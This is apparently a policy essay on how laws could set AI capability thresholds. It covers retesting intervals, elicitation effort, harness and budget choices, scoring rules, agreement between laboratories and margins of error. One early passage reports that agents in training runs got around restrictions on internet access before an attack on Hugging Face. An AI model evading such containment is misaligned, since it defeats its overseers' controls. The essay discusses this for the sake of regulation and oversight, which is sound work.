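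Some useful facts existed before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models under test. A law could presume that a new model is at least as capable as the company's earlier models of similar scale, and require secure testing from the start. The developer could then use test results to rebut the presumption. This rule would combine an early estimate from compute with a capability the company had already measured, but it would miss a smaller model that was unexpectedly good at hacking.

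OpenAI has since adopted its own rule that takes effect during training. It requires monitoring the written reasoning of any model of "GPT‑5.6 Sol capability or higher" whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. A statute that copied this wording would have to specify how a company decides whether a partly trained model has reached that level.

The agents' behaviour was another warning, and detecting it required no benchmark. In May, agents in training runs found ways around the restrictions on internet access, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. A duty to report such an escape, or to stop the run, would have applied about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

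Whether an earlier duty would have prevented the break-in depends on the safeguards it required. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring would have worked, because OpenAI improved it using what it had learned from the incident. Still, OpenAI was already using similar monitoring on many of its training runs in July, but it had not applied it to these tests, and no rule required it to.

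### Testing again after a model changes

A test result describes one version of a model, with one set of tools and one limit on how much computing it may use per task. Developers change all three. Further training can add capability gradually. *No Second Run* found that, for most models, each tenfold increase in later training data raised scores by about the same number of points. With gains this gradual, there is no obvious point at which the changed model becomes a new one, so the law has to set that point.

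The simplest rule is a fixed interval. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, set a three-month interval. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A short interval catches changes sooner, but it can make the tests worse if staff have too little time to draw out what the model can do.

Another rule is to test again after a stated increase in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace it triples in six months, and a rule requiring new tests after a sixfold increase would trigger them after about ten months. If progress doubled in speed, to 81-fold a year,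 the same rule would trigger them after about five months. A law could cover both cases by requiring new tests at whichever limit came first.

Anthropic's earlier policy also called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model could grow that much after a test without crossing a dangerous threshold unnoticed. In October 2024, the company conceded that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. The newer forecasting methods may help, but they have not yet been tried on dangerous capabilities.

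Effective compute also misses changes that involve no training, such as better tools and prompts, which can raise a model's scores while adding almost nothing to the count. A law needs a list of events to cover these changes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A capability test result might likewise hold for a named version of the model, a list of tools and a maximum running budget, and expire when the developer changed the version, used an unlisted tool or exceeded the budget.

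Repeating an automated test costs a frontier developer relatively little. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks costs $3,000 to $5,000, so ten attempts would cost at most $50,000. Requiring new tests after every small software update would still take a lot of skilled people's time.

Developers' own frameworks leave much of this open. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. The policy commits the company to a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The reports cover an internal model only when Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic must assess the model to determine this, so a law that copied the condition would need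 a separate rule for when that first assessment takes place.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on how they allow for later improvements when they assess a model. One developer received 25%. Its framework describes testing with the tools an attacker might use in "the current ecosystem", which leaves open how much better those tools will be a year later.

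### How long a serious evaluation takes

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects public statements about how long outside testers had each model before release. It relies on spot-checked research by an AI model, so individual entries may contain errors.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing |
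| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures show how much time testers got, which may be less than they needed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. By that standard, four weeks is a reasonable estimate for a serious evaluation by testers who already have their tasks and software ready. The 30-day access period in US Executive Order 14409 would be just long enough, leaving little time to repeat a disputed test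 or add safeguards before release.

A review period of that length is too short for a trial with human participants. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks in the laboratory, not counting recruitment and analysis. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run a new trial as a spot-check or when the prediction passed a set threshold. The law could impose a provisional duty based on the prediction, then confirm or lift it based on the trial's result.

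It is difficult to run enough trials to fit the proposed formula, which has a separate weight for each benchmark. Fitting ten weights takes at least ten measurements of uplift. If each measurement takes months, many will be of models that developers have already replaced.

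## Elicitation: fixing how hard the tester must try

When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, published two scores for the model on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out as it plays, and the score compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

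Suppose a law placed a duty on the developer of any model that scored at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3. (The benchmark doesn't measure a dangerous capability, so this is only an illustration.) Astra would be well below the threshold with the first harness and well above it with the second. If the law specified only the benchmark and the threshold, whoever chose the harness would decide whether the duty applied.

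### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model can carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness adds two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it uses compaction, which summarizes a conversation that has grown too long.

OpenAI had described the effect of these features five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness ARC Prize used at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose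 from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of its previous level.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
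| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Standard harness, the effort setting alone changes the score by 45 points. Requiring the highest setting would not always produce the best score, since Astra scored slightly higher at "high" than at "max" with the Provider Adapter.

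For a law concerned with danger, 99.9% is the better figure. Any developer who pays to use OpenAI's models can turn on both features, which also made the test cheaper, so someone with harmful aims would have no reason to leave them off. The Standard figure suits a rule that ranks models, because every company's model gets the same interface. Even then, people can easily compare figures from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

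OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that developers use in practice. That is reasonable advice, but OpenAI gave it when a high score was good publicity. If a high score brought legal duties, a developer would have reason to argue for a simpler harness that produced a lower score.

A harness can also contribute ability that the model lacks. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize excludes such harnesses from its official results because it wants to measure the model's general ability. A regulator may need to count some of them, since an attacker can study a chosen target and build software for it. A workable compromise would let testers adapt the harness to a type of task, such as breaking into a company network, provided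 they had not seen the scored tasks.

### Attempts and budgets

Epoch AI, a research institute, fixed the effort in advance for its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, which consists of 68 unsolved conjectures associated with Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch reports that Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none.

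Epoch made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups, and solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch keeps the official score at 3% because the extra attempts did not follow the fixed procedure. Astra would fall below a legal threshold of 5% on the official run and above it on all attempts combined (7%).

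Some of the difference comes from luck. Astra solved one of the extra problems in one of three attempts. If its true chance on each attempt was a third, it would fail two times out of three when given a single attempt, but would solve the problem about 98% of the time when given ten. The number of attempts also matters in hacking tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. A threshold of 60% would therefore catch Sol if the law allowed four attempts, but not if it allowed only one.

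The right number of attempts depends on the threat. Extra attempts help an attacker who can tell which one worked and can tolerate the failures. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can try thousands of times, whereas an intruder on a live network may alert the defenders with the first mistake.

A spending limit depends on prices that may not exist when the test takes place. When Adamczewski and Bloom tested a pre-release version of Astra for *FrontierMath Erdős*, OpenAI had not published its prices, so they used Sol's instead. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had really cost $545 to $572. Astra had also disproved a third conjecture during that run, but at a true cost of $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed it, reducing the score from three solutions to two. A price cut of 26% would have brought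 the third solution back under $300 without any change to the model. A regulator that tested models before release would often not know their prices either.

A limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, avoids the problem with prices but affects models unequally. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's benchmark of long computer tasks such as filing expense claims, GPT-5.5 wrote about 37,000 tokens per task at a cost of about $25.50. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about 150,000 at about $33.60. A limit of 50,000 tokens would usually have let GPT-5.5 finish but stopped Opus 4.7 early, though their costs were fairly close.

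Testers have not settled on one kind of limit. For another set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a budget of one million output tokens, with four runs per problem and web search allowed. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in the table above cost more. As a nonprofit, ARC Prize can depart from its own cap, but a company would have good grounds to challenge a legal classification based on a run that exceeded it.

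### Full and partial marks

Two testers can watch the same model do the same work and report scores that differ by more than 30 points. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, each with about 27 checkpoints on average. A model's binary score is the share of tasks it completes in full, while its partial score gives credit for each checkpoint it satisfies. If *sᵢ* is the fraction of available credit the model earns on task *i*, and there are *N* tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas as:

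partial score = 100 × (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with *sᵢ* = 1) / *N*

A model that finishes one task out of ten and earns 80% of the credit on the other nine has a partial score of 82% and a binary score of 10%. A model that finishes eight tasks and earns nothing on the other two scores 80% both ways. A legal threshold of 80% would cover both models under partial scoring but only the second under binary scoring.

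The two scores can also rank models differently, so no formula converts one into the other. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 (49.5% to 48.9%) but a lower binary score (13.0% to 18.2%). The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. The larger of the two models in *Qwen-CUA* (2026) had a higher binary score than Opus 4.8 (21.2%) but a lower partial score (53.3%).

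Publishers choose different headline figures. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts the binary score, while OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for Astra. OpenAI's figure also comes from a later version of the benchmark and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* puts that subset at 82 tasks. Comparing 72.6% with Opus 4.8's 20.6% would therefore mix differences in scoring, benchmark version and task set with the difference between the models.

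Small scoring conventions matter when a model's score is near a threshold. One of the 82 tasks in the RSIAgent tests had no valid score because the setup failed, and the researchers counted it as zero. That choice could lower a model's score by up to 1.2 points. A rule would have to cover runs spoiled by such failures, as well as runs in which the model cheated.

For a dangerous capability, full completion is the natural measure of what a model can do alone, because an attack that stalls at the last step usually fails. Partial credit better measures what a model can do with a person's help. A criminal with some skill may be able to supply the one step the model missed, so a high partial-credit score with a low full-completion score is a reason for further testing.

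### Three standards of effort

A legislature could fix the tester's effort at one of three levels. It could require testers to measure the model's performance as deployed, with the tools and safeguards customers get. It could require them to measure the best performance a competent tester can reach at a stated cost. Or it could require them to estimate the best performance a well-funded attacker could reach, such as an intelligence agency that had stolen the model's weights.

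| Standard | Threats it suits | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|
| As deployed | Accidents in ordinary use; misuse by people who can't get around safeguards | On |
| Competent tester, stated cost | Misuse by criminals and small groups; selecting models for scrutiny | Off |
| Well-funded attacker | Theft of the weights; misuse by states | Off, with fine-tuning allowed |

Testing a model as deployed works badly as a trigger for safeguards, even though the deployed product is what reaches the public. When OpenAI ran Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the model scored 100%. The version released to customers refuses to write such attacks. If a law required safeguards only when the deployed product could write such attacks, Astra's safeguards would keep it below the threshold, and OpenAI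 would have no legal duty to maintain them. OpenAI also plans to loosen the restrictions for some users, which would change the deployed score without changing the model.

A law should therefore use a test with safeguards off to decide whether the duty applies, and a test with safeguards on to decide whether the developer has met it. Switching safeguards off means disabling the filters that screen requests and also removing the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous ones, because a tester who sees only refusals learns little about the underlying ability. The tester needs a version of the model without refusal training, or permission to fine-tune that training away, as anyone holding the weights could.

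The competent-tester standard needs a budget, which should match what the attacker in the threat scenario could spend. Suppose a criminal group could spend $50,000 on one attack. Giving a model that much for each of the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench would cost $2 million. The tester has to spend more than the group because it must try every task, while the group attacks only its own target. To reduce the cost, a regulator could give every task a small budget and spend the full $50,000 per task only on a random sample.

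Nobody can directly measure the best that a well-funded attacker could do, because a tester can always try harder. A fixed-budget result can quickly become outdated. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems on Epoch's list had solutions by 29 October 2026, many from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Those 17 include work by people and other AI systems, so they aren't a score for Astra, but the total is much higher than one would have guessed from two solutions at $300 each.

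In practice, a tester can run the test at several budgets and see whether the score is still rising. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 stayed at about 14% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, which suggests that more steps of the same kind would add little, though further training or a better harness might still raise the score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not found the model's limit, and the regulator should allow a margin for that.

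### Guidance on running and reporting tests

Official guidance on this is new and voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drafted NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmark tests, and took comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. NIST's *New Report* announced a companion publication on statistical methods. In August, NIST (2026) sought comments on another draft, NIST AI 200-2, from evaluators and from people who use their reports, such as procurement specialists.

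The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), excludes tests of safeguards and evaluations of agents, though many of its practices apply to the latter. It refers readers to other work on designing harnesses, including the NIST draft and a protocol from METR. A law on dangerous capabilities would depend heavily on these omitted topics, since hacking tests usually run models as agents.

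METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation distinguish spurious failures, such as a badly formatted command that a small fix would correct, from real limits on a model's ability. A regulator could apply this distinction by requiring testers to read a sample of failed attempts, fix the spurious causes and run the test again. Without such a requirement, a low score from a careless tester would look the same as one from a careful tester.

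Better reporting would help even before anyone agrees on a procedure. Brundage and colleagues found that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation. If developers had to report the harness, budget, number of attempts and scoring rule with every score, regulators could at least see which results were comparable.

### What car and appliance tests fix

Other laws specify the test as well as the limit. To get a new car model approved in the European Union, a manufacturer runs it on rollers through a set 30-minute pattern of speeds, at a set temperature and load. A limit in grams per kilometre would mean little without these conditions, because the same car pollutes more when it accelerates harder. The EU introduced this test in 2017 to replace a gentler one that had given unrealistically low fuel consumption figures. It also added a test on public roads, because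 diesel cars that passed in the laboratory were emitting far more nitrogen oxides in traffic.

The two car tests resemble ARC Prize's two harnesses. A laboratory test is easier to repeat and compare, while a road test is closer to real driving. An AI regulator could similarly require both kinds of result and specify which one triggers the duty.

American appliance law shows how to handle a change in test procedure. Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, the Department of Energy's tests must reflect a representative average use cycle and must not be unduly burdensome. If a new procedure changes a product's measured efficiency, the department must also adjust the legal standard, which it does by retesting products that only just met the old one.

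A regulator that moved to a better harness would need to do the same with models near the threshold, because no single factor would convert scores from one harness to the other. The richer harness multiplied Sol's score on the public games by 2.9 but Astra's best score on ARC Prize's unpublished games by only 1.6, partly because Astra had reached the top of the scale.

The average-use rule is a poor fit for dangerous capabilities. It works for refrigerators because their effect on energy demand comes from millions of ordinary households. Most people never try to use an AI model to attack a hospital, and the harm comes from the few who do. The test should therefore reflect what a capable misuser could do, while still limiting the burden on companies, as the appliance law does.

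### A model clause

For a hacking test under the competent-tester standard, a clause might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

A model meets the threshold if it scores at least 60% on the designated version of the designated test, under these conditions:

- (a) The tester shall run the model once with the agency's reference harness and once with every relevant tool and memory feature that the developer offers to customers or uses internally. The higher score counts. The tester may adapt a harness to a type of task, but not after seeing the scored tasks.
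- (b) The model has four attempts at each task, and one success is enough.
- (c) An attempt that has not succeeded ends only when the model has used both $300 of computing and one million output tokens. If the model has no published price, the tester shall use the price of the developer's latest released model, and later price changes do not alter the result. The tester shall try every reasoning setting and use the best score.
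- (d) The developer shall supply a version of the model without training to refuse dangerous requests. The tester may spend up to $50,000 on fine-tuning it, using material other than the scored tasks.
- (e) The developer shall switch off safeguards that block or filter requests. Controls that keep the model inside the test environment stay on. A separate test with safeguards on may show that the developer has met its duty, but does not remove the duty.
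- (f) A task counts only if the model completes it in full and by permitted means. The tester shall repeat any run that a fault in the test equipment spoils, and shall report partial scores separately.
- (g) If the agency changes any of these conditions, it shall retest models near the threshold and adjust the threshold to match.

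## Agreement between testers and the margin of error

Two competent laboratories could follow a clause like that exactly and still report different scores, because a language model's output is partly random and no clause can specify every detail of a test.

Measurement scientists call a test repeatable if the same tester, using the same equipment, gets about the same result again. They call it reproducible if a different tester, using different equipment in a different place, also gets about that result. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high gives repeatable results, but they aren't reproducible, because a doctor's scale will show a different weight.

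A metric that triggers a legal duty must be reproducible because several parties may run the test. The developer tests first to see whether the law applies, the regulator checks the result, and if they disagree, a court may want its own expert to test again. If the score depended on the tester, companies with equally capable models could face different duties, and a developer could choose a laboratory that tended to report low scores.

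### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes have been working on this since November 2024 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

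The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, explored questions of method in its first joint exercise, a trial run on one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

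The third exercise, first published in July 2025, appears to be the latest. Every current member except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

One part of it tested whether two AI agents behaved safely when a task involved fraud or private data. Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and members graded the transcripts in languages they knew. Two language models also graded them. One model's grades differed from the human grades on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23% to 41%. Both models tended to grade more leniently than people, so two institutes that relied on different graders could report quite different scores for the same transcripts.

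Human graders also handled unclear cases differently. Some chose pass or fail, while others more readily marked the case as impossible to grade. The account gives two headline pass rates for one model in English, 57.1% in the Canadian institute's chapter and 60% in the French institute's. The second figure may leave out ungradable cases, since 89 passes are 57.1% of 156 tasks but 60.1% of 148.

The other part of the exercise is closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation. The British, European and Australian institutes ran two open models, labelled E and F, on the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench and 79 easier ones in Intercode. Each task hides a string of text for the model to find, which makes grading simple. The institutes agreed on common starting settings, with ten attempts at each task, and then each varied different settings. The results therefore show how much the settings matter, but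 they don't directly compare the institutes.

Some settings affected one model much more than the other. When testers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. (The account's list of key findings swaps the two models.) A different prompt lowered Model E's Intercode score from 67.5% to 62.0%. The statistical analysis found no significant effect from changing the prompt, but a drop of that size could still decide whether a model near a threshold crosses it.

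Faults in the test setup also affected the scores. A keyword search found signs of faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one Intercode task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, both models failed all ten attempts, probably because the test machine could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. That result was repeatable, but a laboratory with a different internet connection might have got a different one.

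To check whether chemistry laboratories agree, an organiser sends them all the same sample and compares their results. Similarly, several AI institutes could be given the same model and tasks, each run the whole test independently, and have every score published. The network could then measure how much its members' scores differ.

### Developers' scores and independent scores

Commercial benchmarks provide some evidence on this, though not for dangerous capabilities. Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can do software work by typing commands into a computer, and version 4.0 has 66 tasks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it published scores for its own models and for OpenAI's, which the Japanese outlet ASCII reproduced in *Anthropic Announces “Claude Opus 5.5”*. A leaderboard for the same version appears in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. (Snorkel AI helps to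 fund the benchmark.)

| Model | Anthropic's figure | Leaderboard figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.4% | 64.8% ± 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 58.2% ± 2.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 57.9% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 53.9% ± 3.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 37.3% ± 3.8 |

All five pairs of scores agree to within the leaderboard's margins of error. Anthropic's figure is higher than the leaderboard's for its newest model but lower for its two older ones, so there is no sign that it consistently overstates its own models' scores. The two sets of figures may not be fully independent, however, because the scores for Sol are identical and Anthropic could have taken its score from the leaderboard.

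Testers' agreement on one version of a benchmark may not carry over to the next. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes a version 4.1 that keeps the same 66 tasks but updates the programs that check the answers. A model's score could change between the two versions even if its answers did not.

The gaps are wider on a related test, Terminal-Bench-Science. Anthropic reported 52.6% for Fable 5.1, while Snorkel AI lists 40.0%, so a legal threshold of 50% would fall between the two scores. For Astra and Opus 5.5, Snorkel AI's figures are 3.5 and 4.6 points higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic used version 0.1, and Snorkel AI's summary gives neither a version nor a margin of error. The two may have used different tasks, but there is no published explanation.

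A difference in harnesses is a likelier explanation for another large gap. OpenAI reported 82.7% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, according to R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5*. The testing company Vals AI measured 73.2% using a harness called Terminus 2, according to its *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1 lists the same model at 78.2% with Terminus 2 and 83.4% with OpenAI's own harness. A similar difference on version 2.0 would account for about 5 of the 9.5 points between OpenAI's and Vals AI's results.

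Scores can differ this much even when they come from one company. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the technical document it published with the model, gives a score of 74.6% on version 2.1. Anthropic got 82.7% with another harness, according to R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026). The leaderboard score is 78.9%, about halfway between the two. In these cases the setup seems to matter more than whether the tester is independent. A regulator might therefore accept a developer's own score more readily if it came from the prescribed setup and an outside laboratory could repeat the test.

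### What ten runs can show

Chance would produce differences even if every laboratory used an identical setup. Suppose two testers each give a model ten attempts at breaking into a simulated network, and the law sets its threshold at a 50% success rate. The first tester sees three successes and the second sees six. (Ten attempts is a realistic number, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported results of this size.)

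Each result is compatible with a range of true success rates, usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval. The method for calculating the interval captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. The exact interval is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and about 26% to 88% for six. Both include the 50% threshold, so neither tester can say which side of it the model is on.

The two results are also consistent with each other. If the true success rate were 45%, two testers with ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about 26% of the time. A regulator that treated such a gap as evidence of bad testing would often be wrong.

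More attempts narrow the interval. For *n* independent attempts at a true success rate *p*, the margin either way is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Measuring a success rate of 50% to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 385 attempts (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05²). Halving the margin takes four times as many. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that each attempt on the UK institute's simulated networks costs $3,000 to $5,000, so 385 attempts would cost between $1.2 million and $1.9 million.

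Most models would not need all 385 attempts. If a model succeeds in each of its first ten, the interval runs from 69% to 100%, which is clearly above the threshold. A law could require a small number of attempts at first, and the full 385 only when the early results are close to the threshold.

### More runs or more tasks

The calculation above covers a single task, but a benchmark has many. Its tasks are a sample of everything an attacker might try, and the sample may happen to suit a particular model. Repeating the same tasks won't correct this. If a student sits the same ten-question exam a hundred times, an examiner learns precisely how well the student does on those ten questions, but little about how well they know the rest of the course.

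If the tasks are a random sample, the two sources of error add up as follows:

variance of the score = *B*/*T* + *W*/(*T* × *r*)

Here *T* is the number of tasks and *r* is the number of runs per task. *B* measures how much the model's true success rate varies from task to task, and *W* measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra tasks shrink both.

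The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical model that succeeds half the time on average. Its success rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, so it usually succeeds at some tasks and almost always fails at others.

| Tasks | Runs of each task | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 400 | ± 25 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | ± 13 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | ± 5 points |

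Even an unlimited number of runs would only reduce the margin for 40 tasks from 12.7 to 12.4 points. In the third joint exercise, Seah and colleagues likewise found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts but changed little between five and ten.

New tasks are harder to get than new runs because someone has to write each task and check that it works. Testers are also short of time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the model's release and tested its capabilities on five tasks, one of which was a whole dataset. METR aimed to gather evidence about AI research ability and did not try to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

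Published margins often cover only one of the two sources of error, which are variation between runs and the choice of tasks. Astra's margin of ± 2.8 points on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard reflects variation between runs. If the benchmark's 66 tasks were a random sample from a larger family, the margin could be as wide as 12 points.

The margin of error that applies in law depends on how the statute defines the trigger. If the trigger is a score on 66 named tasks, only variation between runs counts, and a developer cannot object that the tasks happened to suit its model. If the trigger is the ability to carry out a kind of attack, variation from the choice of tasks also counts, and the developer can argue that other tasks would have given a different answer. A trigger based on the score is easier to enforce, but the legislature's real concern is the ability, so someone still has to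 show that the 66 tasks represent it well.

### Deciding what happens near the line

Because some error always remains, the law has to specify what happens when a result is close to the threshold. Testing laboratories use a decision rule, which sets in advance how to account for measurement error. The simplest rule is to ignore the error and compare the score with the threshold.

Other rules use a cutoff some distance from the legal limit, and the gap between the two is called a guard band. If a factory has to supply shafts no wider than 10.00 mm and its gauge is accurate to 0.02 mm, it might accept only shafts that measure 9.98 mm or less. The factory throws away some good shafts so that its customer very rarely receives a bad one.

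Traffic law usually allows for measurement error in the driver's favor, so that very few drivers under the limit are convicted, even though some over it escape. German authorities typically subtract 3 km/h from speed camera readings up to 100 km/h and 3% from higher readings. In England and Wales, the drink-driving limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 ml of breath, but police have traditionally not prosecuted below 40. Drivers give two breath samples, and only the lower one counts.

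A capability trigger could use a guard band on either side of the threshold. The following table gives the chance that the duty applies to models with three true success rates, given a threshold of 50%, a test of 385 independent runs and a guard band of 5 points.

| Rule | Duty applies from a measured score of | True rate 45% | True rate 50% | True rate 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard band | 50% | 2.5% | 50% | 97.5% |
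| Band protects the developer | 55% | Under 0.1% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Band protects the public | 45% | 50% | 97.5% | Over 99.9% |

If a result inside the band counts in the developer's favor, a model at 55% avoids the duty half the time, although the legislature meant to cover it, and the public bears the consequences. If the result counts in the public's favor, a model at 45% comes under the duty half the time, and its developer pays for safeguards the legislature did not mean to require.

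With only ten runs, the choice of rule decides most cases. If the duty applies only when the whole 95% interval is above 50%, the model must succeed at least nine times to trigger it. If the duty applies unless the whole interval is below 50%, two successes are enough to trigger it. The two rules therefore give different outcomes for any result from two to eight successes. Under the first rule, which favors developers, a model with a true success rate of 75% would avoid the duty about three times in four. Under the second, which favors protecting the public, a model with a true rate of 25% would be subject to the duty equally often.

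The rule also affects how much testing a developer will pay for. If the regulator has to prove that a model is above the threshold, a small, noisy test makes that harder, so the developer gains from fewer runs. If the developer has to prove that its model is below the threshold, more runs help it avoid an unnecessary duty. ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking manufactured parts, similarly counts measurement error by default against whichever side is trying to prove its case.

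A single statute could apply both rules to the same score, putting the burden of proof on the developer for reporting or further testing and on the regulator for a ban on release.

The guard band also has to allow for differences between laboratories. If their results varied with a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin on a 385-run test would rise from 5 points to about 9, and further runs at the same laboratory could not reduce it below about 8. Nobody can yet set this part of the band with confidence for a dangerous capability, because the institutes have not published the necessary comparison of results between laboratories.

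If a result fell inside the band, the law could impose a provisional duty and order a second round of tests, perhaps at another laboratory. All the runs would have to count towards the final score. Otherwise, under a rule with no guard band, a developer whose model was exactly at the threshold could run the whole test three times and have about an 88% chance of at least one score below it.

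## Resistance to manipulation by developers and by models

All of those margins assume that the developer and the tester both want an accurate result. Once a score triggers legal duties, the developer may have reason to want an inaccurate score.

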